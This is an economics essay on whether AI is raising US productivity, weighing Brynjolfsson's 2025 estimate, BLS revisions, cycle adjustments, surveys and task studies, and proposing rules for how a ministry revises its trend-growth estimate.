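The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from AI have begun to arrive. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025. The economy expanded steadily that year, although a revision cut the number of new jobs from 584,000 to 181,000. The revision removed about 0.25% of all US jobs, so it added at most a quarter of a point to productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in private nonfarm business at 2.2% for the year. Brynjolfsson wants to see several more periods of strong growth before he calls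 it a trend.

Torsten Slok of Apollo, by contrast, saw no sign of AI in the figures for jobs, productivity or inflation in February. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics found one in the information and communication industries, where output rose while employment fell. Brynjolfsson treats weak hiring as a sign that companies need fewer people, whereas Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that it may be holding productivity back.

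Productivity growth looks weaker after adjusting for the business cycle. When demand is strong, companies run their machines and staff harder, which raises output per unit of input without any new technology. In Haver Analytics' *No Free Lunch for the Fed or the Treasury* (2026), the economist Ethan Harris notes that the San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP rose 1.1% over the past year, but fell 0.4% after this adjustment. If both figures are right, harder use of existing resources contributed about 1.5 points. But economists can't directly observe how hard resources are being used, so they infer it from signs such as hours per worker. Harris was also writing in August, before BLS published the strong third-quarter figures.

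Revisions may still change estimates of productivity growth. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters. Its output estimates stayed the same, so estimated average productivity growth since late 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. Later data lowered it to 2.1%.

On balance, the evidence favours a return to ordinary growth after a weak decade. A boom is quite possible, but there is no sign of a surge yet.

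### Earlier signs and how they mislead

Company surveys can show a technology spreading before it affects national output. The bank BMO describes an Atlanta Fed survey from March 2026 in which more than half of nearly 750 executives said their firms had invested in AI. Most reported gains, with the largest in finance and professional services. But a company that buys a few subscriptions counts the same as one that rebuilds its whole business, and executives have reasons to speak well of their own investments. Adoption can also take a long time to affect output. Syverson notes that over half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, 30 years after engineers had standardised the modern supply.

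Studies of single tasks measure AI's effect on productivity directly. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Multiplying such a gain by the share of the economy's costs it affects gives an estimate of its effect on national output. If AI raises productivity by 15% in work that accounts for 5% of costs, output gets a one-time increase of about 0.75%. This estimate can be too high if workers spend the saved time waiting for somebody else's approval, or far too low if AI later takes over the whole job. Workers' own estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, but workers may still misjudge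 how much time it saves them.

Investment shows what companies expect, and many of them can be wrong at the same time. A collapse in investment also doesn't prove that a boom has ended. Technology spending fell sharply in 2001, yet productivity kept growing, and Kahn and Rich recall that this finally convinced many economists that the faster trend was real.

Long-term real interest rates should rise when investors expect faster growth, but investors have to learn the trend from much the same figures as everyone else. When Edge and colleagues built this learning into a model of the economy, a permanent rise in productivity growth raised long-term rates only gradually, as in the late 1990s. Low real rates are therefore weak evidence against a boom that has just begun, and high rates may come from government borrowing instead.

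### Rules for revising the estimate

A ministry can update its estimate every quarter, but it should set the dates for changing policy in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to hold a review whenever the news is good. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If the trend never changes and a ministry runs the 95% test every year on the accumulated data, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. With a test every five years, the chance is about 8%.

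The people who make the estimate should not depend on those who want to spend the proceeds. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve set up a task force on productivity and jobs. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), it works independently and has to "follow the evidence". It is less reassuring that Kevin Warsh moderated three of the four sessions at its November conference, because the task force might have to contradict his optimism about AI. Publishing the method beforehand would let outsiders check whether the result followed from it. Kahn already posts new estimates from his model after every BLS productivity release.

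Forecasters should also give good and bad surprises the same weight. Suppose a ministry uses the simple updating rule but responds only half as strongly to bad years as to good ones, because bad years are easy to blame on the weather or a strike. Even if trend growth never changes, the ministry's estimate of it will drift upwards until it is about 0.4 percentage points too high. A 30-year forecast based on that estimate would overstate final GDP by about 12%. A government that fears stagnation more than it welcomes a boom can hold a larger reserve without biasing its forecast.

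Finally, the estimate should move gradually. If a ministry expects 1.5% growth and sees 3% for three years, the updating rule raises its estimate to about 2.0%, which leaves much less to reverse if the good years turn out to be luck. But the rule is far too slow for a surge. If trend growth jumped from 1.8% to 5.0%, the estimate would still be only 2.8% after three years, long after the change had become obvious.

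A ministry could deal with this by calling an extra review whenever growth over two years averages more than 2.5 percentage points above or below its estimate. Ordinary swings would push growth that far above the estimate in about one two-year period in 100. A sudden surge would have about a three in four chance of doing so within its first two years.
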